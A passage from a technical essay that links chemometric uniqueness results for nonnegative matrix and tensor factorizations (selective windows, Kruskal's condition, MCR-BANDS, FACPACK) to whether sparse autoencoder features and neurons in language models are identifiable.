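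Manne's approach requires the chemist to know the windows. *Definition and detection of data-based uniqueness in evaluating bilinear (two-way) chemical measurements* (2015), by Rajkó and three colleagues, studies cases in which nonnegativity alone determines a profile. Its test for *data-based uniqueness* requires the whole feasible set, and Gillis and Rajkó note that working algorithms for computing it handled at most four components. In 2022 Lakeh, Abdollahi and Rajkó proposed a version of the test that starts from a single solution, and Gillis and Rajkó turned it into a theorem.

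Applied to spectra, the theorem assumes noise-free data whose rank equals the number of components $s$. The spectrum of substance $k$ is identifiable if two conditions hold:

1. Some sample contains only substance $k$.
2. At the wavelengths where $k$ does not absorb, the spectra of the other $s - 1$ substances are linearly independent.

The first condition is a *selective window* and the second a *full-rank zero region*. These conditions are sufficient. In any other nonnegative factorization of the same data, the candidate spectra must add up, in nonnegative amounts, to the spectrum of the pure sample. A candidate with a positive value at any wavelength where $k$ does not absorb cannot be part of that sum, because no other term could cancel that value. The pure sample must therefore consist only of candidates that are zero throughout the zero region.

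Only one such candidate can exist. By the second condition, the data restricted to the zero region have rank $s - 1$, so at least $s - 1$ of the $s$ candidates must be non-zero somewhere in that region. The remaining candidate must make up the pure sample alone, so it equals the spectrum of $k$ up to scale.

The same theorem applies to concentrations if we swap the roles of samples and wavelengths. In the worked example, only substance 2 absorbs at the third wavelength, and the pure sample contains no substance 2. Those two facts fix the amounts of substance 2, just as they fix the spectrum of substance 1.

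In the picture of nested polygons, the two conditions mean that the inner and outer polygons share a corner. Any triangle between them must contain that point, so one of its corners must be there.

Gillis and Rajkó also prove that a measured spectrum on an edge of the outer polygon can be identifiable. For example, the outer polygon could be a square containing a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (0.2, 1) and (0.8, 1). If (0.5, 0) were not a corner of the solution, two corners would have to lie on the bottom side of the square, one on each side of that point. The one remaining corner could not cover both points on the top side. So (0.5, 0) is fixed, but the other two corners can slide outward along the top.

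**A factor that is unique only locally.** The second condition of the theorem is easy to underestimate. Lakeh and colleagues had required only a place where $k$ is zero and the other components are positive. Gillis and Rajkó show with three samples and four wavelengths that this is not enough:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 3 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

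(They write it with rows and columns exchanged.) One explanation of these data is that all three samples are pure. The first spectrum, (2, 1, 1, 0), is then zero at the fourth wavelength, where the other two are 2. Every factorization close to this one must contain (2, 1, 1, 0). But the factorization on the right fits exactly without it, treating the first sample as an equal mixture of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The theorem does not apply because the zero region contains only one wavelength, so the other two spectra have just one entry each there and cannot be linearly independent.

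As with the four triangles between two hexagons, perturbing the first solution slightly and refitting it would not reveal the alternative.

Gillis and Rajkó provide a program that checks whether a given solution meets the conditions of their uniqueness theorems. On a published chromatography data set with five components, the program certifies two of the five concentration curves and one of the five spectra as unique. It can also use a profile it has certified to help certify others, much as chemists subtract a resolved substance from the data to reveal new selective regions.

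They also analyzed a collection of 9,394 documents with 19,528 distinct words, where the components are topics. The equivalent of a selective window here is an *anchor word*, which occurs in only one topic. They computed factorizations with every number of topics from 1 to 100, and all of them were unique according to the theorem.

This result is weaker than it sounds. As they point out, the certificates apply to the low-rank approximations, not to the original word counts, whose rank is at least 800. The algorithm they used also builds each topic from a part of the data that it treats as pure, so the approximation satisfies the first condition by construction.

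### Separability and a weaker condition

The simplest guarantee of full uniqueness is *separability*, which Donoho and Stodden introduced to this field. The concentrations are separable if each substance is the only one present in at least one sample, and the spectra are separable if each substance is the only one with a signal at some wavelength. If both are separable, the factorization is unique. Gillis and Rajkó consider this requirement too strong for most data sets.

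Separability of one factor does not guarantee a unique answer. Suppose the two spectra are (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4), so that each substance has a wavelength where the other's spectrum is zero, and the samples are the three mixtures from the original example. Nonnegativity still allows $a$ and $b$ to be anything from 0 to 1/4.

An additional rule can still select the right answer. Neymeyr, Kubis and colleagues (2026), in *Why is the Peak Group Analysis so effective for IR spectra analysis?*, consider a method that looks for the nonnegative spectrum with the smallest sum of squares, given its height at a chosen peak. This rule makes the answer unique. The answer is also correct if every substance has a wavelength at which only it absorbs, because any admissible candidate is then a nonnegative sum of true spectra, and extra terms only increase its sum of squares. In the small example, the rule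 selects $a = b = 0$, one end of each range. On infrared data from a rhodium catalyst, the method extracted nine component spectra, some with slight artefacts.

The *sufficiently scattered condition* relaxes separability while keeping full uniqueness. With three substances, plot the proportions in each sample as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for pure samples. Separability requires a sample at every corner. The weaker condition requires only that the convex hull of the samples contain the circle inscribed in the triangle. For any number $r$ of components, the cone generated by the rows of $C$ must contain every nonnegative vector $x$ with

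$$x_1 + \dots + x_r \;\ge\; \sqrt{r-1}\;\lVert x \rVert$$

Six samples can satisfy the condition even if none is pure. For example, each could contain two of the three substances in the ratio 3:1, with one sample for each choice of major and minor substance. At a ratio of 2:1, the hull would only just contain the circle, and the same triangle turned upside down would also enclose all six samples. A second part of the definition excludes such borderline cases.

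Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in 2014 that the factorization is unique if the concentrations and the spectra both satisfy the condition. They also showed that checking the condition is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem.

### Which conditions an SAE can meet

Applying these conditions to an SAE again relies on reasoning from the equations. A pure sample corresponds to an input that activates only one feature. Such inputs are rare when a typical token activates dozens of features, and the design of a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ almost excludes them.

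The zero region of a spectrum has no direct counterpart in a feature dictionary, because feature directions can have negative entries. The proof of data-based uniqueness assumes that no term can cancel an excess, but an entry of −2 in one direction can cancel an entry of 2 in another. The theorem therefore does not apply to feature dictionaries, and neither do the guarantees that require both factors to be separable or sufficiently scattered.

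Pure inputs would still help, but only with a sparsity penalty. In the worked example with signed directions, the pure sample keeps $a$ from being positive, but nothing keeps it from being negative. If every feature had a pure input and the directions were linearly independent, the true directions would be the tightest set that surrounds the data. An L1 penalty on directions of length one would then favour them over every other exact factorization of the same size. By the triangle inequality, building a vector of length one from other vectors of length one requires a total strength of at least one, so a wider set of directions cannot lower the penalty.

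This argument fails when features outnumber dimensions. In the earlier example, the three directions 120 degrees apart surround the whole plane, so no set is tighter than another.

The support condition also applies here in full. Suppose feature A is active on every input where feature B is active, as happens with nested features. One can then make small changes to A's strengths and B's direction together without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features, so a penalty that counts active features stays the same. Because directions have no sign constraint, $\epsilon$ can be positive or negative.

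Manne's theorem is more encouraging, because intersecting two subspaces requires no assumption about signs. If two groups of inputs share exactly one active feature, and the directions of all the features in both groups are linearly independent, then the spans of the two groups intersect only along the shared feature's direction. This holds even if that feature is never active alone. The whole dictionary may have more features than dimensions, because only the features in these two groups need to be linearly independent.

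The difficulty is finding the groups. In a chromatogram, neighbouring moments share most of their substances, and the rank of a short stretch gives the number of substances in it. Tokens have no such order. A group of inputs that uses $m$ features must also contain at least $m$ inputs to span the space of those features, so many tokens would have to use the same small set of features.

An SAE lists the inputs on which each feature is active, but its encoder produces the zeros on all other inputs by design. In a TopK SAE, a feature may be zero only because it ranked just below the cutoff. Using the list to certify a direction would repeat the problem with the topic models, where the certificates applied to the approximation rather than the data.

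## Adding information from outside the data matrix

When the zeros in the data do not determine a unique answer, chemists add information that the spectra do not contain, such as a sample of known composition, a rate law for the reaction or another kind of measurement. Each has a rough counterpart for neural networks. Interpretability researchers can also read the network's weights, a source of information that chemists lack.

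### Reference samples and rate laws

In the first worked example, the spectra were (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4), and nonnegativity let both $a$ and $b$ take any value from −1/4 to 1/4. A chemist who buys substance 1 and measures its spectrum can impose that spectrum as an equality constraint, as Tauler does. This constraint sets $a = 0$ but, like the pure sample in the previous section, leaves $b$ free, so the amounts of substance 1 remain uncertain.

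A chemist can answer that question with calibration samples. If the amounts of substance 1 are known in two samples where the ratio of the substances differs, the candidate amounts $c_1 - b\,c_2$ can be proportional to the known ones only if $b = 0$. This fixes the amounts of substance 1 in every other sample, though its spectrum remains uncertain. *Strategy To Obtain Accurate Analytical Solutions in Second-Order Multivariate Calibration* (Ghaffari, Olivieri and Abdollahi, 2018) uses a constraint of this type, which ties the area under a resolved profile to the calibration data. Together with nonnegativity and other standard constraints, it reduced the feasible set to one solution even when the profiles overlapped severely.

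A rate law constrains the whole concentration curve. Suppose substance 1 turns into substance 2, and at equal time intervals the remaining amounts of substance 1 are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. They level off at 0.2, where the reverse reaction balances the forward one. A chemist who wrongly assumes that the reaction is irreversible will look for a curve that falls by a constant fraction toward zero. The feasible set contains one:

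| | True solution | Solution under the wrong rate law |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts of substance 1 | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Spectrum 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) |
| Spectrum 2 | (1, 2, 4) | (1.6, 2, 3.4) |

Both solutions give (2.8, 2, 2.2) for the second measurement and agree on all the others. The wrong law treats the final equilibrium mixture as pure substance 2 and so overestimates the forward rate constant by 25 percent. It still fits the data exactly, so the chemist cannot detect the mistake from the fit. The correct law would fit a range of solutions if the equilibrium point were unknown, so the wrong law gives a unique answer here only because it makes a false assumption about that point.

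Sawall, Rahimdoust and colleagues, in *Soft constraints for reducing the intrinsic rotational ambiguity*, distinguish hard models, which a solution must satisfy completely, from soft constraints, which need to hold only approximately. Kinetic models are usually hard models. Typical soft constraints require a concentration curve to be smooth, have a single peak or stay near zero during a stated window.

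One way to apply soft constraints is to add a penalty for each violation when calculating the feasible set, and to reject any candidate whose total penalty exceeds a tiny threshold. Violations within a stated tolerance carry no penalty. In one application to infrared measurements, normalized concentration curves could deviate by up to 0.03 from a single-peaked shape. A soft constraint used this way can shrink the feasible set but not enlarge it. In a simulated reaction where one substance turns into a second and then a third, the single-peak rule shrank the set only modestly.

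A smoothness constraint with no tolerance for curvature would reject every concentration curve except a straight line, which would usually leave no solution. A preference for smooth curves, unlike a constraint, selects one solution without shrinking the feasible set.

Labelled inputs are the closest equivalent to calibration samples for neural networks. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found directions for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal by comparing prompts that differ in a single concept. Such a direction could serve as a known dictionary entry, but as with the purchased substance, fixing one entry would leave much of the rest undetermined.

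The parallel is also limited because a chemist's reference is the substance itself, whereas a label records a concept that a person chose and that the network may not represent with a single variable. A wide dictionary could include an incorrect reference direction and still reconstruct the activations well, much as the wrong rate law fitted the spectra. An SAE's sparsity rule carries a similar risk. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ allows each token at most 32 features, a limit that nobody derived from the network.

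### A third direction of measurement

Fluorescence lets chemists remove rotational ambiguity without a reference or a rate law. A fluorescent substance absorbs light at one wavelength and emits it at others. Changing the excitation wavelength changes the brightness of the emission but, to a good approximation, not the shape of its spectrum.

Let the three samples from the first example contain fluorescent substances with emission spectra (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4). At a second exciting wavelength, substance 1 shines twice as brightly and substance 2 as before. The two data matrices are

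$$D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3.4 & 2 & 1.6 \\ 2.5 & 2 & 2.5 \\ 1.6 & 2 & 3.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6.6 & 3.6 & 2.4 \\ 4.5 & 3 & 3 \\ 2.4 & 2.4 & 3.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting $D_1$ from $D_2$ removes substance 2. The first row of $D_2 - D_1$ is (3.2, 1.6, 0.8), which is 0.8 × (4, 2, 1), and the other rows are also multiples of (4, 2, 1). Similarly, $2D_1 - D_2$ contains only substance 2. The chemist does not need to know the factors 1 and 2 in advance, and can find them by searching for the two values of $\lambda$ at which the rank of $D_2 - \lambda D_1$ drops from two to one.

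The general argument uses the matrix $T$ from before. Write $D_1 = CS^{T}$ and $D_2 = CGS^{T}$, where $G$ is diagonal and holds the brightness factors $g_1, g_2, \dots$ of the substances. If $T$ mixes the factors, the new ones must fit both matrices, with some new diagonal matrix $G'$ in the second. This requires $G'T = TG$, or, entry by entry,

$$t_{ij}\,(g_i' - g_j) = 0$$

When all the $g_j$ are different, no row of $T$ can have two non-zero entries, so $T$ can only reorder and rescale. This argument does not depend on the signs of $C$ and $S$, so it would also work for feature directions with negative entries, where nonnegativity of the code alone is not enough.

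With more than two matrices, chemists call data of this form *trilinear*, and the decomposition PARAFAC or CP:

$$x_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}$$

In the example, $i$ indexes samples, $j$ emission wavelengths and $k$ excitation wavelengths. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) traces the model to Harshman and to Carroll and Chang, who published it separately in 1970.

Kruskal gave the best-known uniqueness condition in 1977. The *k-rank* of a matrix is the largest $k$ for which every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold the three sets of factors, the decomposition into $R$ components is unique up to order and scale when

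$$k_A + k_B + k_C \;\ge\; 2R + 2$$

The example has $R = 2$ and three k-ranks of 2, so the condition just holds, with 6 on each side. If the second wavelength had doubled the brightness of both substances, $D_2$ would be $2D_1$. The two columns of brightness factors would be proportional, their k-rank would be 1, and the sum would fall to 5. With three substances and brightness factors of 2, 1 and 1, subtraction still isolates the first substance, but the other two can mix freely.

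A different failure occurs when the profiles change shape between matrices. In chromatography, a substance may emerge a little earlier in one run than in the next, so the runs do not share concentration curves and the data are not trilinear. Ghaffari and colleagues developed their calibration constraint for non-trilinear data.

Kruskal's condition allows more components than dimensions, so it is relevant to overcomplete dictionaries. If each factor matrix has ten rows and its columns are in general position, the three k-ranks are 10 each and a decomposition with up to 14 components is unique. A researcher could treat a network's layers as the third direction, with tokens and activation dimensions as the other two. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the k-ranks are at most 768 for the feature directions, 12 for the layers and $R$ for the tokens, where $R$ is the number of features. The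 condition then guarantees uniqueness for at most 778 features, far fewer than the tens of thousands in a wide SAE. Larger decompositions might also be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But trilinearity would require every feature to keep the same direction in all layers, and its strength to vary across layers in the same proportions on every token. This seems unlikely, because a network transforms its representation from layer to layer.

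There is little work to compare with this calculation. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability as the second least developed area it surveys, after tokenization, with three substantive works. One of these, TensorLens, expresses a whole transformer as one fourth-order tensor that depends on the input. It describes how the model computes its output but does not split activations into components that a uniqueness theorem would cover.

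### Differences between paired inputs

Joshi and colleagues take information from pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text expresses five concepts, and the two texts differ in three of them. If activations are linear in the concepts, so that $z = Ac$, subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels the two shared concepts.

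Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns a linear dictionary for these differences, with as few changed concepts per pair as possible. The activations come from the final token after the model's last layer. The theorem behind the method makes four assumptions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of all concepts that ever change within a pair are linearly independent.
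3. The observed changes span the whole space of those concepts.
4. For any two of those concepts, some pairs change the first without the second, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Under the first three assumptions, perfect reconstruction determines the concepts only up to an invertible matrix, which is the same rotational ambiguity that chemists face. Joshi and colleagues limit the average number of active entries to the true average number of changed concepts. They prove that this limit, together with the fourth assumption, determines the concepts up to order and scale.

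For example, suppose half the pairs change only concept 1 and the other half only concept 2, so the true code has one active entry per pair. If the first entry instead equals $\delta_1 + a\,\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in the two concepts, then every pair that changes concept 2 activates both entries. The average number of active entries per pair rises to 1.5, which exceeds the limit.

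The fourth assumption includes the support condition from the previous section, applied to changes. For any two concepts, each must sometimes change without the other. If concept 2 in the example changed only together with concept 1, the mixed code would have as many active entries as the true one. This method therefore also fails for nested concepts, unless the researcher can find or write pairs that separate them. Otherwise, the assumption is weak enough to hold even if every pair changes all but one of the varying concepts.

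Pairing inputs also helps with superposition, because only the concepts that vary within pairs need independent directions. A model could represent millions of concepts in about a thousand dimensions, and the theorem would still apply to a data set in which only a few hundred vary. The dictionary would contain only those concepts, and a different collection of pairs would give a different dictionary. The method also depends on knowing the right sparsity limit. In practice, training replaces the limit on the number of active entries with an L1 limit, which the theorem does not cover. Joshi and colleagues report that, in experiments with several language models and data sets, SSAEs recovered identifiable concepts and often steered models better than standard SAEs and some supervised methods.

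### Why neurons have preferred axes

The network's architecture provides a different kind of outside information. Each layer of a transformer includes an MLP block, which multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the block's *neurons*. The block reads its input from the *residual stream*, a running vector that all layers share, and adds its output to that vector.

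One can rotate the residual stream without changing what the network computes, by applying the reverse rotation in every matrix that reads from it and the same rotation in every matrix that writes to it. (Some kinds of normalization and some training algorithms treat the coordinates separately, which weakens this symmetry in practice.)

The neurons do not have this freedom. Suppose two neurons receive the values 3 and −1. ReLU turns them into (3, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (2.1, 2.1). Rotating first gives (2.8, 1.4), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the two orders give different results, rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. A matrix of neuron activations does not contain this fact, but anyone who knows the architecture can use it to rule out almost every $T$.

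Even special axes need not have simple meanings, because a neuron could still respond to a mixture of underlying components. Two recent papers assume nonnegative activity and a penalty on energy use, and derive conditions under which neurons would not mix components.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) study a network with one hidden layer that must reconstruct linear mixtures of several sources. Its hidden activities cannot be negative, and training minimises the sum of the squared activities and squared weights. The code the network learns depends on how the sources occur together. The table compares two codes for a pair of sources with perpendicular directions. One gives each source its own neuron, and the other rotates the sources by 45 degrees and shifts the results so that each neuron's lowest activity is zero. The sum of squared weights is the same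 in both codes.

| Values of the two sources, equally frequent | Mean squared activity, one source per neuron | Mean squared activity, sources mixed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the values fill a square right to its corners, with sides parallel to the source axes, and representing the sources in separate neurons takes less energy than mixing them. In the second row, extreme values of one source occur only with middle values of the other, so the values fill a diamond and mixing takes less energy.

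Dorrell and colleagues make this exact with an ellipse calculated from the sources' covariance, their lowest values and the overlap between their directions. The optimal network gives each source its own neurons if and only if the convex hull of the source values contains this ellipse and touches it only along the axes. This condition extends the sufficiently scattered condition to signed directions, and they describe it as the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-NMF.

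A second theorem is directly relevant to retraining. If the neurons' responses are different enough from one another, every optimal network for the same task contains the same neurons in some order. The paper also calculates when a variable should occupy one neuron instead of two with opposite signs. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, one neuron is optimal when the variable is 0 on more than half of the inputs. Most features of a language model would easily meet that condition.

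In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove a similar result for classifiers. In their model, an input's class sets the typical strength of each underlying component, and the strengths then vary independently and are never negative. Among the encoders that classify optimally, the one with the lowest mean squared activity assigns exactly one component to each neuron. In simulations with ten random seeds, networks with ReLU outputs slowly reached this arrangement, while networks with linear outputs kept mixing the components.

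This theorem requires exactly as many neurons as components. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer neurons, the optimal encoder is generally nonlinear and does not recover the components even up to a linear mixture. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more components than they have neurons, so the theorem cannot explain clean neurons in such networks. The theorem's other assumptions vary in importance, since alignment persisted under moderate changes to the distribution of strengths but deteriorated substantially when components could be negative.

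They also tested real networks, whose components are unknown. In all twelve directed comparisons among four image models, neurons that scored as more interpretable tended to have a closer match in the other model. The relationship was weaker among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. One would expect this if interpretable neurons reflect components that separately trained networks share, although an easily described pattern might recur for other reasons.

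### How clean the neurons of language models are

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had contributed to the early work that made neurons look hopeless to interpret. In one 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

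The new estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90 percent of neuron *poles* have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Activations in the Qwen models can be negative, so they violate the nonnegativity assumption of the theorems above. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

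Cammarata recommends treating the 90 percent figure as a rough guide, since it depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and what one counts as a single job. Someone who treats "iy" and "do it yourself" as separate concepts would count fewer clean neurons.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies more on interventions. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single mode of operation or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages in which a neuron fired from random text. The study also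 found some polysemantic neurons, which perform several unrelated jobs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs because it fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

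This claim is weaker than saying that each neuron only ever contributes one concept, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions but never two at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The neurons therefore supply fixed directions, which the residual stream lacks by itself, and the network computes the strength of each. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, which gives 36,864 directions, or 48 per dimension. Everyone who studies the same model gets the same list, but a model trained from another seed will have different neurons. The list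 also does not cover what the attention layers and token embeddings add to the stream. In tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers dispute how widely the favourable results apply. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) regard polysemantic neurons as widespread. They separate each neuron's activations into several semantic modes, and the resulting explanations match the neuron's behaviour better than explanations produced in a single pass. The disagreement is partly about how to count, because Tigges and colleagues also divide neurons into modes but weight each mode by its effect on the model.

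inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that lists the neurons active on one token would therefore become longer as models grow. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that decides which tokens each expert receives. That check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues tested.

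The choice of text could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the Goodfire descriptions would still predict behaviour on gibberish, jailbreak prompts or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron might have a different function on unusual text than on ordinary text, and safety researchers care most about the unusual cases.

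Transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, allow a direct comparison between neurons and learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies a class of transcoder features that each track a single neuron in their encoder direction, decoder direction and activations. The remaining features vary across training seeds and do not match the block's first-order computation, which is its response to small changes in the input. However, they represent many interpretable concepts that the neurons' directions do not, so a researcher who uses only neurons gets a fixed dictionary but loses those concepts.

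## Measuring how wide the range is

When the constraints leave more than one answer, a chemist needs to know how much the answers differ. They might differ by a slight shift in one peak or by the identity of a substance. Formulas give the exact range for two components and noise-free data. For larger mixtures and real measurements, chemists use numerical methods that search the feasible set for its extremes, map it or draw samples from it.

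### The largest and smallest share of the signal

The method now called MCR-BANDS describes each component by one number, its share of the total signal:

$$f_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ik}\,s_{jk}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}}$$

Tauler built it on a 1999 proposal by Gemperline. It works as follows:

1. Find one feasible factorization. A common program for this, MCR-ALS, alternates between solving for the concentrations with the spectra held fixed and solving for the spectra with the concentrations held fixed.
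2. Choose a component, and vary the entries of $T$ to make its share as large as possible without breaking any constraint.
3. Make the same component's share as small as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other components, which takes $2s$ optimisations for $s$ components.

The gap between the largest and smallest share indicates how ambiguous the component is. In the first worked example, with spectra (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4), the share of substance 1 is

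$$f_1 = \frac{(1+a)(1-b)}{2\,(1-ab)}$$

The true share is 50 percent. The largest is 74 percent, at $a = 1/4$ and $b = -1/4$, and the smallest is 26 percent, at $a = -1/4$ and $b = 1/4$. These two solutions give spectrum 1 as (4.25, 2.5, 2) and (3.75, 1.5, 0), which are the two ends of its range.

If spectra can have negative entries, positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum. Tauler therefore offers a second version that divides the norm of $c_k s_k^{T}$ by the norm of $CS^{T}$. An SAE would need this version. Zhang, Zhang and Tauler (2019) emphasise in *Evaluation of the extension of rotation ambiguity associated to multivariate curve resolution* that MCR-BANDS works for any number of components and any type of constraint.

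The two extreme solutions do not always enclose the whole range. Neymeyr, Golshan and colleagues proved in *Does the signal contribution function attain its extrema on the boundary* (2019) that they do for noise-free data with two components, provided that the data do not split into unrelated subsystems. With three components, each spectrum has two free coordinates, so a single number cannot specify both.

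The same paper gives a counterexample, a simulated reaction in which X turns reversibly into Y and Y into Z. The spectrum that gives Y its largest share lies inside the area of feasible solutions, not on its edge. To check that the optimiser had not failed, Neymeyr and colleagues fixed the spectrum of Y at each of 745 grid points and started 16 optimisations at every point, and the maximum was still in the interior.

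They knew of no earlier published case like this, and still consider MCR-BANDS an often useful approximation that takes little computation. A large gap proves that a component is ambiguous. With three or more components, a small gap is less conclusive.

### One wavelength at a time

*Estimating the boundaries of the feasible profiles in the bilinear decomposition* (Olivieri, 2021) introduced a more thorough search called sensor-wise N-BANDS. Its predecessor, N-BANDS, optimises each component's share of the summed spectra and is designed for noisy data. After fixing the scale, the sensor-wise method finds the largest and smallest values that any feasible spectrum can have for each component at each wavelength. It does the same for the concentrations at each time point. Joining these values gives an upper and a lower curve, which together form an *envelope*.

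In the worked example, we can scale spectrum 1 so that its second entry is 2. Its first entry can then range from 3.4 to 5 and its third from 0 to 1.6, but the two must add up to 5. The envelope's upper curve, (5, 2, 1.6), is therefore not a feasible spectrum. An envelope gives the correct limits at each wavelength but does not show which values can occur together.

Andersons, Olivieri and colleagues proved in *How does sensor-wise N-BANDS relate to the area of feasible solutions* that these extremes always lie on the boundary of the area of feasible solutions, whatever the number of components. A spectrum's value at one wavelength is a linear function of its coordinates, so with three components, the points that share a value form a straight line, and changing the value shifts the line sideways. The extreme values occur where the moving line last touches the area. That last contact is never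 inside a dent in the boundary, so some weighted sums of the right singular vectors fit inside the envelope but are not feasible.

This accuracy requires many more optimisations. In the same paper, a simulated data set has three components, 21 time points and 101 wavelengths. MCR-BANDS needs 6 optimisations for it, and the sensor-wise method needs 732. Olivieri nevertheless found the computing time acceptable for up to eight components. An open problem is that the method reports a separate envelope for each component even when the area of feasible solutions is a single connected region.

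### Mapping and sampling the feasible set

*Polygon inflation* maps the area of feasible solutions for three components. The algorithm starts with a small polygon inside one patch of the area and pushes its corners outward until they reach the boundary. It then keeps adding corners along the edges and pushing them outward until new ones barely change the shape.

At every step, the algorithm checks whether a point is feasible. It makes the point's coordinates the first row of $T$ and searches for other rows that leave no forbidden negative values in either factor. The FACPACK software, described by Sawall, Kubis and colleagues in *Handling experimental data in FACPACK* (2026), minimises a penalty for such values and accepts the point if the penalty falls below $10^{-10}$. FACPACK also offers ray casting, which sends rays from the origin and records where they cross the area. The software can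 handle four components too, but Andersons and colleagues consider mapping very difficult beyond four because the sets become hard to handle and visualise.

Sampling avoids the need for a map. Laursen and Hobolth (2021), in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions*, developed a method for any number of components and applied it to counts of mutations in cancer genomes. Beginning with one feasible factorization, it replaces one spectrum $s_i$ by

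$$(1-\lambda)\,s_i + \lambda\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is another of the current spectra. The algorithm computes the interval of $\lambda$ that keeps both factors nonnegative, picks a value from it at random, and continues from the new factorization. It stops when the observed range of profiles has almost stopped growing.

In *Sampling-based computation of the sets of feasible solutions and feasible bands* (2025), Sawall, Andersons and colleagues extended the method to noisy data. They found that choosing $\lambda$ mostly near the ends of its interval covers the range in fewer steps. For 979 infrared spectra with four components, sampling took 22.8 seconds and ray casting took 27.8 minutes. For another data set with three components, polygon inflation was slightly faster than sampling.

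Every sampled factorization is feasible, so the observed range can be too narrow but never too wide. The algorithm moves in connected steps, so it cannot jump to a separate solution. Given the two hexagons with exactly four triangles between them, it would stay at its starting triangle, and the measured range would be zero despite the four solutions.

### How much negativity to allow

All these methods must be modified for real data, because noise usually gives every best-fitting factorization with the chosen number of components some negative entries. MCR-BANDS and sensor-wise N-BANDS allow a slightly worse fit. FACPACK keeps the best fit but allows small negative entries, down to $-\varepsilon$ times the largest entry in the same profile.

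In the 2026 paper, Sawall and colleagues applied this rule to infrared measurements of three rhodium compounds, with 208 spectra and 1,453 channels. The data have little noise, but subtracting the background left many small negative entries. As a result, no spectrum is feasible under strict nonnegativity.

The method estimates the tolerance from the data. A filter smooths each profile by fitting a cubic polynomial to 21 neighbouring points at a time, and the differences between the profile and its smoothed version give the standard deviation of the noise. The method multiplies this standard deviation by 2.5, because only about 0.6 percent of normally distributed errors fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below zero. The tolerance is the average of the result and the size of the most negative entry, both divided by the largest entry in the data.

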